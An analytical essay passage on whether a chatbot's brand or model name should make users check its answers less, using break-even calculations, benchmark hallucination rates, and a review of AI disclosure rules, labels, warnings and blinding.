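Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a hotel booking can be cancelled for free, and the traveller will lose $200 if that is wrong. Reading the hotel's terms would catch the error 80% of the time, and the traveller values the time it takes at $10. If the chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong, checking saves an average of 0.10 × $200 × 0.8 = $16. That is more than $10, so the traveller should check. At an error rate of 5%, checking saves only $8, so the traveller should not. The two amounts are equal at an error rate of 10 / (200 × 0.8), or 6.25%.

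Suppose a famous name convinces the traveller that the error rate is 5%. If the rate is 5%, skipping the check is right and saves $2 on average. If it is actually 10%, each skipped check loses $6 on average. The label has the same effect on checking in both cases, so an experiment that found people checking less under a famous name would not show that they were making a mistake.

An unfamiliar name can mislead people too. If it makes the traveller believe 10% when the truth is 5%, each unnecessary check wastes $2.

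A name should change the decision only if it moves the estimated error rate past the break-even point. Learning that a system is wrong 20% of the time instead of 30% is good news, but the traveller should still check. The break-even point itself depends heavily on the loss:

| Loss from an error | Error rate above which a $10 check is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $10 | None, since a check saves at most $8 |
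| $20 | 62.5% |
| $200 | 6.25% |
| $2,000 | 0.625% |
| $20,000 | 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600 |

Reputation matters most for moderately important decisions. If checking an answer costs $10, a restaurant recommendation isn't worth checking whoever makes the chatbot, but a child's drug dose is, unless the error rate is extraordinarily low.

The formula assumes that checking never leads users to abandon a correct answer, but this can happen when web pages are misleading, as some were in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. It also leaves out what users learn about the system by checking it, which would make early checks more valuable than later ones. The loss has to include harm to other people, because a doctor who counted only her own inconvenience would check too little, whatever the system's brand.

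### When is a name good evidence?

A label effect on checking is warranted if the name is good evidence of how likely the answer is to be wrong. Otherwise it is unwarranted, even if the answer happens to be right. For a name to justify less checking, it has to meet three conditions:

- It tracks accuracy on the task at hand.
- It refers to the version that is actually running.
- It adds something to what the answer itself shows.

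In experiments that put different names on identical content, the name is unrelated to quality, but participants usually don't know that. Someone who trusts the same text more when it is attributed to a flagship model than to a "mini" one may be reasoning sensibly from false information. Greater trust is harder to justify when the label itself gives no reason for it. In one case, people trusted a machine more when its stated accuracy was 50% on a two-way question, which is no better than guessing.

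### Do higher-ranked models make fewer errors?

Much of a model's prestige comes from rankings, so recent test results can help show whether the first condition holds. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the survey on Chinese models, also tests AI models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At its highest effort setting, however, it had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on the firm's test of factual knowledge. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4% in October for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked well below the leaders.

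This does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page that describes the test, defines the rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of admitting it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, we multiply this rate by the share it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, the top model in late October, got 58% right and had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it answered about 5% of all questions wrongly (0.42 × 0.11).

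The firm did not state what percentage of questions Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got right in that comparison, but it can be estimated from the firm's other figures. Each model's knowledge score appears to be the percentage it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. This formula matches both Gemini models' scores to within rounding. Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50%. If a is the share it got right, then a − 0.50 × (1 − a) = 0.48, which gives a ≈ 0.65.

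| Model | Overall index score | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

The last column matters most for checking, because a user who gets no answer already knows to look elsewhere. Carbon and Opus 5.5 were one point apart overall, but when Opus 5.5 gave an answer, it was nearly three times as likely as Carbon to be wrong. Argon ranked lowest of the three but had the most reliable answers. If the traveller's questions were as hard as these, a $10 check would prevent an average loss of about $34 with Opus 5.5, $12 with Carbon and $7 with Argon, so it would be worth paying for with Opus 5.5 and Carbon but not with Argon.

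The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives only an upper limit. Artificial Analysis reports that only Fable 5.2 got more questions right, so Astra must have got more than about 65% right. It therefore gave wrong answers to at most 0.35 × 0.59, or roughly 20%, of all questions.

Argon's caution has a drawback, since it did not fully answer half the questions. A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model is capable. On an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate (1%). Someone who picked a chatbot by this rate alone could end up with one that rarely answers.

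All these percentages come from difficult questions that the models had to answer without tools such as web search. Error rates in everyday use are probably lower, particularly when a chatbot can look things up. The table is better evidence of how the models compare than of how often any of them will give a traveller a wrong answer.

### Why rank and guessing come apart

Most of the nine tests in the Index have little to do with factual recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, avoiding hallucinations counts for 5% of the total and answering factual questions correctly counts for 10%. The gap between rates of 59% and 4% is therefore worth only 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points. That is more than the gap between first and third place in late October, but a model can easily offset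 it by writing better code.

A model's rank also depends on which tests Artificial Analysis includes in its Index, so one model can become more prestigious even if neither it nor its rival has changed. The firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records that Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points in September. After the firm revised the Index in October, Astra led by seven points.

On another index, the leading model depends on the task. Lee compared models for the research group Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 points to 164 and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 164 to 167 on software engineering. Its overall lead would therefore have been a poor reason for a programmer to check its code less than Fable's.

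A company's more prestigious model does not always guess less than its cheaper one. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper version of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 55%, slightly below Astra's 59%. Sol may still make more errors overall, because it may know less.

### Is the famous model the one that answered?

A reputation belongs to a particular model, but people often know only the name of the app or the company. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon in the Gemini app in November. Someone who had started checking Gemini less because of Argon's 4% would have needed new evidence for Neon, even though the app was still called "Gemini".

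A newer model can also be more reliable than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A user who still distrusted OpenAI's models because of the first figure would overestimate how often the newer one guesses.

An exact version number doesn't fully guarantee performance either. Many companies run copies of models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public, and some cut costs by storing those weights less precisely or limiting the length of answers. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 such services with copies the firm ran itself. On three tests combined, 24 services scored significantly lower, and chance alone would produce only a few such results. Customers of those 24 services were using the model they had been promised, but its published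 scores overstated the performance they were getting.

### What does the answer already show?

A system's name is most useful when the answer itself gives the reader little evidence of whether it is right. Suppose one system is wrong 10% of the time and a better-known one 5% of the time. Each gives an answer with a link to an official page that, at a glance, appears to agree. If such links are ten times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, the odds of an error fall from 1:9 to 1:90 for the first system and from 1:19 to 1:190 for the second. The chance of error is now about 1.1% for the first and 0.5% for the second. Both are far below the traveller's break-even rate of 6.25%, so the name no longer affects the decision.

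Visible signs of trouble can also make the name irrelevant. Suppose an answer gives two different cancellation deadlines, and such contradictions are ten times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. The chance of error then rises to 53% for the first system and 34% for the better-known one, so the traveller should check the answer whichever system gave it.

Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggested that readers often can't see such signs. These readers have the best reason to use a name as evidence, but they are also the least able to notice when the name is misleading.

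### When reputation is the best evidence available

A defender of reputation could reply that these conditions ask too much. Hardly anyone knows how often a chatbot is wrong about hotel bookings, so people who don't rely on a good name will realistically have to guess. Rankings can also be informative. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second both overall and for factual questions answered correctly, so its prestige was a fair guide to how much it knew. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* argues more generally that a model's intelligence "generally translates across use cases", though it acknowledges that specific tests may be more relevant to some of them.

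A system's reputation is a good reason to choose it when nothing else is known, but a weaker reason to leave its answers unchecked. A ranking shows which model did better, but whether to check depends on how often the model is wrong, and even the best available model may be wrong too often. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the group sets for its employees.

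Models also make some mistakes on easy questions. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time they are asked. The best model did so on 92.4% of them, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. One wrong answer across repeated attempts fails the question, so the chance that any single answer is wrong could be far lower than 7.6%. It is therefore unclear whether the best model's error rate is above or below the break-even rate for a $200 loss.

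Someone who is unsure of the error rate can still use the formula by averaging over the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. If a good name leaves the traveller thinking that 5% and 10% are equally likely, the expected rate is 7.5% and a check saves $12 on average, so it is still worth paying $10 for. The name would justify skipping the check only if it made the traveller more than 75% sure that the rate is 5% rather than 10%.

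Users could also test a system on their own questions, but this takes longer than most people would expect. If checks catch 80% of errors, the traveller would have to check 59 answers in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6.25%. The developer might replace the model before then. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, according to a headline from Artificial Analysis. Until developers publish error rates for particular tasks, most people will have to rely partly on reputation, which will be more useful for choosing a system than for deciding whether to skip the check.

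## Should disclosure rules take labels into account?

If developers do not publish error rates for particular tasks, a law could require them to. Most existing disclosure rules for AI are meant only to let people know that a machine is answering them or made what they are looking at.

A pharmacy with a chatbot on its website could make any of four disclosures:

- "You are chatting with an AI."
- The name of the chatbot's maker, the model it runs on and the version.
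- "In tests, 3 in every 100 answers about doses were wrong."
- "Check all doses against the leaflet in the box."

A notice that a chatbot is an AI is the same for every chatbot, so it gives users no reason to check one more than another. The maker's name is a brand label, which may be good or poor evidence of accuracy. A warning to check the answers doesn't give the error rate, which users need to decide whether checking is worth the time.

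### What do current rules require?

In the table, "hidden data" means information inside a file that software can read but people do not normally see.

| Rule | That it is AI | Maker and version | Performance | Warnings or known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (not yet in effect) | No separate duty | Maker | Yes | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | Yes, for images, video and audio | Both, in hidden data | No | No |
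| China's labelling measures | Yes | Maker, in hidden data | No | No |
| US health-IT rule | No separate duty | Maker | Yes | Yes |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is already obvious. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. These duties took effect as scheduled on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). For systems already on the market, companies had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty.

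Article 13 requires much more, but only for systems the act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The instructions for such a system must identify its maker and give its accuracy, its known limits and the measures for human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

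Even then, Article 13 will not give most chatbot users an error rate. Ordinary chatbots are not usually high-risk, and the instructions for high-risk systems go to the organisation that uses them, so a job applicant assessed by one may never see the instructions. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

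The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a full brand label. Providers with more than a million monthly users must embed hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems generate, giving the provider's name and the system's name and version number. They must also offer users a visible AI label and a free tool for reading the hidden data. The act does not cover text, so it does not affect most chatbot answers. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

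China issued its AI labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect that September, as Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) note in *See, trust, and interact*. The rules require visible AI labels on many kinds of content, along with hidden data that includes the provider's name or code.

The 2024 version of the US health-IT rule requires developers of certified medical-records software to give clinicians access to "source attributes" for predictive tools. These include who developed a tool, how well it performed in tests and which uses to avoid. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals that rely on them may need to check the current text.

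### Why name the maker and version?

The simplest reason is accountability, since someone harmed by following a chatbot's advice needs to know whom to complain to. In the EU, the maker's identity also affects which authority is responsible. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise systems built on another company's model, such as a bank's chatbot.

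A version number also helps people trace faults. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, an investigator has to know which version gave it before trying to reproduce the error. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports this problem with Mistral, a French chatbot. The researchers were asking it the same questions every day when, in late September 2026, Mistral moved their account to a new interface. The average length of its comments on presidential actions rose from 31 characters to 90, its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its average stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92.

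Mistral had described the new interface in its release notes but had not said which model runs in "Think" mode. The change in behaviour could have come from a different model, different instructions to the same model, or both. A model's version number alone might therefore not explain a fault. It would be more useful to record a version and date for the whole product, including the settings the company chose.

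Users are unlikely to notice reliably that a model has changed without being told. In Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, 252 people each completed eight searches. After every search but the first, they judged whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about the rate expected from guessing.

Participants answered "different" in 57.0% of cases where the model had changed and in 61.6% of cases where it had not. This looks like a general tendency to answer "different", with no sign of an ability to detect changes. The researchers add that participants were better at noticing a change than at noticing that the model had stayed the same (38.4% correct), but this tendency could explain the difference.

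With the same settings, the older model returned an average of 378 possible matches for each portrait and the newer one returned 20. Participants could see the number of results from both searches side by side, but they usually had a new portrait each time, so they could plausibly have attributed any difference to the portrait.

They still rated the newer model as more accurate, so the switch affected their opinions even though they could not reliably identify it. Similarly, a chatbot user could start trusting a product more, or less, without realising that a different model is now answering.

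Users may notice changes in a chatbot's tone more easily than changes in its accuracy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained within hours that the new model seemed cold, according to VentureBeat. But OpenAI had announced that switch, and tone shows in every reply. Few users would notice if a chatbot's error rate on tax questions rose from 5% to 10%.

Finally, a name and version let people use test results. A published error rate for one version is little help to someone who cannot find out whether that version is running.

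### When is a name also an endorsement?

A name can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a small company builds a legal chatbot on a famous model and writes its own instructions for it. A rule requiring the company to name the model prominently would put "Powered by GPT-6" above every answer. Users might take the model's reputation as a guarantee of the legal advice, even though nobody had tested the model with the company's instructions. The same rule could disadvantage a competitor whose model is more accurate but little known.

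How serious this is depends on how much names affect people. Morabito and colleagues found that a description can raise a model's ratings, while Liu and colleagues found that an American or Chinese label had little detectable effect on how much a chatbot changed people's opinions. No experiment has shown that a maker's name reduces checking. The endorsement argument is therefore a reason to be careful about where a name appears, but it is too weak to justify removing the name.

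For accountability and fault tracing, an investigator only needs to be able to find the name afterwards, so it does not have to be prominent. California and China already handle this with hidden data in files. A chatbot could do something similar for text by attaching a record of the maker, version and date to each answer, which users could open or export with a complaint.

This would do less for informed choice, because few people would open the record before relying on an answer. A company could instead show the name on the page where people choose a product or model and leave it out of the answers. People would then see the name when a reputation is most useful, and less often when they are deciding whether to check a particular claim.

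### Would a trustworthiness label work better?

A regulator could add its own label, like the energy rating on a fridge. Pfeuffer (2026) tested this in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, with 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria. They rated pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, each with the logo of an invented brand. Some products also had a traffic-light label. Participants read that green, yellow and red meant that a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to a high, intermediate or low degree.

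The colours had a very clear effect. Participants trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." made no detectable difference, with or without a label. Participants rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow one.

Pfeuffer considers this last result a bias and a strong argument for compulsory labels. But the result may reflect a sensible guess, because someone who knows only that products can be red, yellow or green has good reason to rate a particular product somewhere in the middle. The stronger argument for a label is that it could replace this guess with information, if the colour is accurate.

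The experiment also made the colours hard to ignore, because each participant saw all three several times and had little else to judge a product by. Someone who has used a chatbot happily for two years would have that experience to weigh against a red label. Since the brands were invented, the results do not show whether a poor label would outweigh a famous name.

The findings also don't rule out an effect of labels on a brand's reputation. The evidence favoured no effect on brand ratings by about 25 to 1, but participants gave those ratings at the end, after seeing 16 unfamiliar logos once each. They may not have remembered which logo had appeared with which colour. Pfeuffer also notes that a single pairing is rarely enough to change how people feel about a brand.

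Pfeuffer did not measure checking, but a green label might reduce it without good reason. The Commission's criteria include privacy and fairness as well as technical reliability, so a chatbot could earn a green light mainly for handling personal data well and still get many drug doses wrong. The most important condition for checking less is that the label tracks accuracy on the task at hand, and a single colour for overall trustworthiness does not meet it.

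Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher responded more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. This result was exploratory, but it raises the possibility that labels would be least helpful to people who know little about AI.

### Do warnings make people check?

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice is easy to add and applies equally to famous and obscure products. There is only weak evidence that these notices change users' opinions, let alone their behavior.

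In October 2023, researchers showed 508 German adults a conversation in which "ChatAI", an invented chatbot, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. They rated the information about 0.13 standard deviations less credible than the other participants did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 0.30 lower to 0.05 higher, so the warning could still have a modest effect.

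Many participants seem to have missed the point of the notice, since more than half failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. Excluding those who failed did not change the results. The chatbot's answers were also correct, so anyone who read the notice and still found them credible made no mistake. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the claims about sunscreen, which a notice could lead people to do without lowering their ratings.

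Stronger wording in disclosures may not help much. Warnings about a flattering chatbot changed what people thought of it but not how much it influenced them. Kloft and colleagues found that people expected an AI to help them even after reading that it was unreliable.

Chen and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to checking because they tracked where people looked. They showed social media posts to 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China. Some pupils saw the label "Image is AI-generated" under news posts with AI-generated pictures. Others saw a longer label that described how the AI had learned from many images and ended with "Please carefully discern."

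| Label on news posts | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 seconds |
| Short AI label | 2.8 seconds |
| Longer label with a warning | 2.3 seconds |

Pupils who saw the request to be careful spent the least time looking at the posts, and they were less willing to share them than pupils who saw no label. The request may have led them to dismiss the posts instead of examining them, but each group had only about 20 pupils, so the estimated differences in time are imprecise.

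The short label reduced trust in the news posts, and Chen and colleagues take the pupils' continued attention to the text as a sign of "fact-checking awareness". That is generous, because reading a post for another third of a second does not test whether it is true. A short AI label on replies from automated accounts, however, increased the pupils' trust in those accounts and their willingness to interact with them. Even the plainest disclosure can therefore raise or lower trust depending on the setting.

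A specific warning might work better than a general one. For example, a chatbot could add "Compare this dose with the leaflet" only to answers that contain a dose. Users would know which claim to check and which source to use, and they might take longer to start ignoring the warning because they would see it less often. None of the experiments described here tested such a warning.

Employers could also train staff to check AI output. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, companies only have to take measures to support AI literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

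### Can hiding the name help?

Blinding removes a label effect completely if nothing else reveals which system it is. Some model comparisons already use blinding, such as LMArena, where people vote between unnamed models.

In August 2025, an anonymous developer built a similar website for people who were arguing about GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to VentureBeat, users saw pairs of answers to the same prompt and picked the one they preferred, for 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The developer instructed both models to give short, unformatted answers, since their style would otherwise have revealed which model was which. At the end, users learned which model they had chosen more often.

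Among people who posted their results online, a slight majority preferred GPT-5. This is poor evidence of which model the public prefers, because people chose whether to take the test and whether to post. An individual's result can also mislead. About a quarter of the time, someone with no preference would still pick one of the models at least 13 times out of 20. A split of 15 to 5 or wider would be much better evidence of a preference, because it would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

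Preference is also different from accuracy. The website used a version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5 made 80% fewer factual errors when it used its reasoning mode. A blind vote on short answers could therefore fail to measure the improvement in accuracy, which matters most for deciding how much to check.

A company choosing a chatbot for its staff could get more useful results by testing several products on its own questions. One employee could remove the product names, and others could mark each answer right or wrong against a reliable source. The company could then choose based on accuracy rather than fame, although the test would not change how staff check the chosen product later.

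Blinding users to an AI system's maker is much harder in everyday use. People usually know which app they have opened, and many pay for a particular brand. Hiding the maker would also make it harder to complain and would deprive users of what is sometimes good evidence of a system's quality.

Hiding the source of a text might not increase checking. In Buchanan and Hickman's experiment, people bought fewer fact-checks when they had to guess a text's author than when they saw a label. The experiment did not compare AI brands, but it is some of the closest evidence available on checking, and it counts against hiding the source.

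### Could the name come after a first judgement?

A product could show the answer, ask the user how likely it is to be wrong or whether they plan to check it, and only then reveal the model's name. The user would have to examine the answer on its merits but could still consider the name afterwards.

Revealing the model's name only after a first review would suit workplaces where staff check answers from several systems. A lawyer could mark the doubtful citations in a draft before learning whether a flagship model or a cheaper one wrote it. If the lawyer then skipped some of the checks because of the name, the software could record that decision, and the firm could later find out whether those citations were correct.

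An extra question before every answer would annoy someone asking a chatbot about train times, and many people would click through it. The question would also achieve little in an app that runs only one company's models. Nobody appears to have tested whether revealing an AI's brand late changes how closely users check its answers. An experiment would have to keep tracking whether users check after the name appears, because someone who planned to check an answer might decide not to when they see a famous name.

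### Would error rates beside the name help?

A name is often a poor guide to accuracy because people have to guess what it implies. Stating an error rate for the task would leave them less to guess. The hotel guest described earlier might read, "In tests of this version on 1,000 booking questions, 70 answers were wrong."

That is an error rate of 7%, which is above the traveller's break-even rate of 6.25%, so the $10 check seems worthwhile. But the figure is an estimate. Its approximate 95% margin of error is

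1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

The true rate could therefore be between about 5.4% and 8.6%, which includes rates at which the traveller should not check. With 10,000 test questions and the same share of errors, the range would narrow to between 6.5% and 7.5%, and it would be clear whether the traveller should check. A rule on error rates would need to require enough questions and a new test when the product changes. Someone other than the maker should choose the questions, because the maker could lower its measured error rate by choosing easy ones.

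Yin and colleagues found that accuracy figures can change how far people follow a model. But people can find a percentage alone more reassuring than the same figure explained as a frequency, so "wrong in 7 of every 100 tests" is probably safer wording than "93% accurate". Researchers have not yet compared these two phrases on a chatbot.

There is less evidence on checking, and it is less encouraging. The uncertainty scores in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reduced outside checking. This shows that numbers on the screen can change how much users check, but it doesn't show that they help users pick out the answers that need checking. An error rate for a task would help even less with picking them out, because it would be the same for every booking answer.

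A regulator should not judge a disclosure rule only by how many checks users make, because a very low error rate would be a good reason to check less.

### Testing a rule before imposing it

No study has yet shown that any of these remedies improves how people check one AI brand compared with another. Regulators could find out whether they do before making any compulsory, because large chatbot companies can run experiments that university researchers cannot afford.

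A company could randomly show some users the model's name above each answer and others only a link to it. Unlike most laboratory studies of labels, this would not deceive anyone, since the name would be accurate in both groups. Detecting a drop in the checking rate from 40% to 39% would take about 37,500 people per group. The total of 75,000 would be 7.5% of the users of a service with one million, the size at which California's act begins to apply.

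The company's logs would miss most checks on other websites, so a smaller group of volunteers could install a browser extension to record those checks, as in Yazan and colleagues' study. Some of the volunteers' questions should have known answers, so researchers can see whether a disclosure helps people catch errors or only makes them check more answers that were already right.
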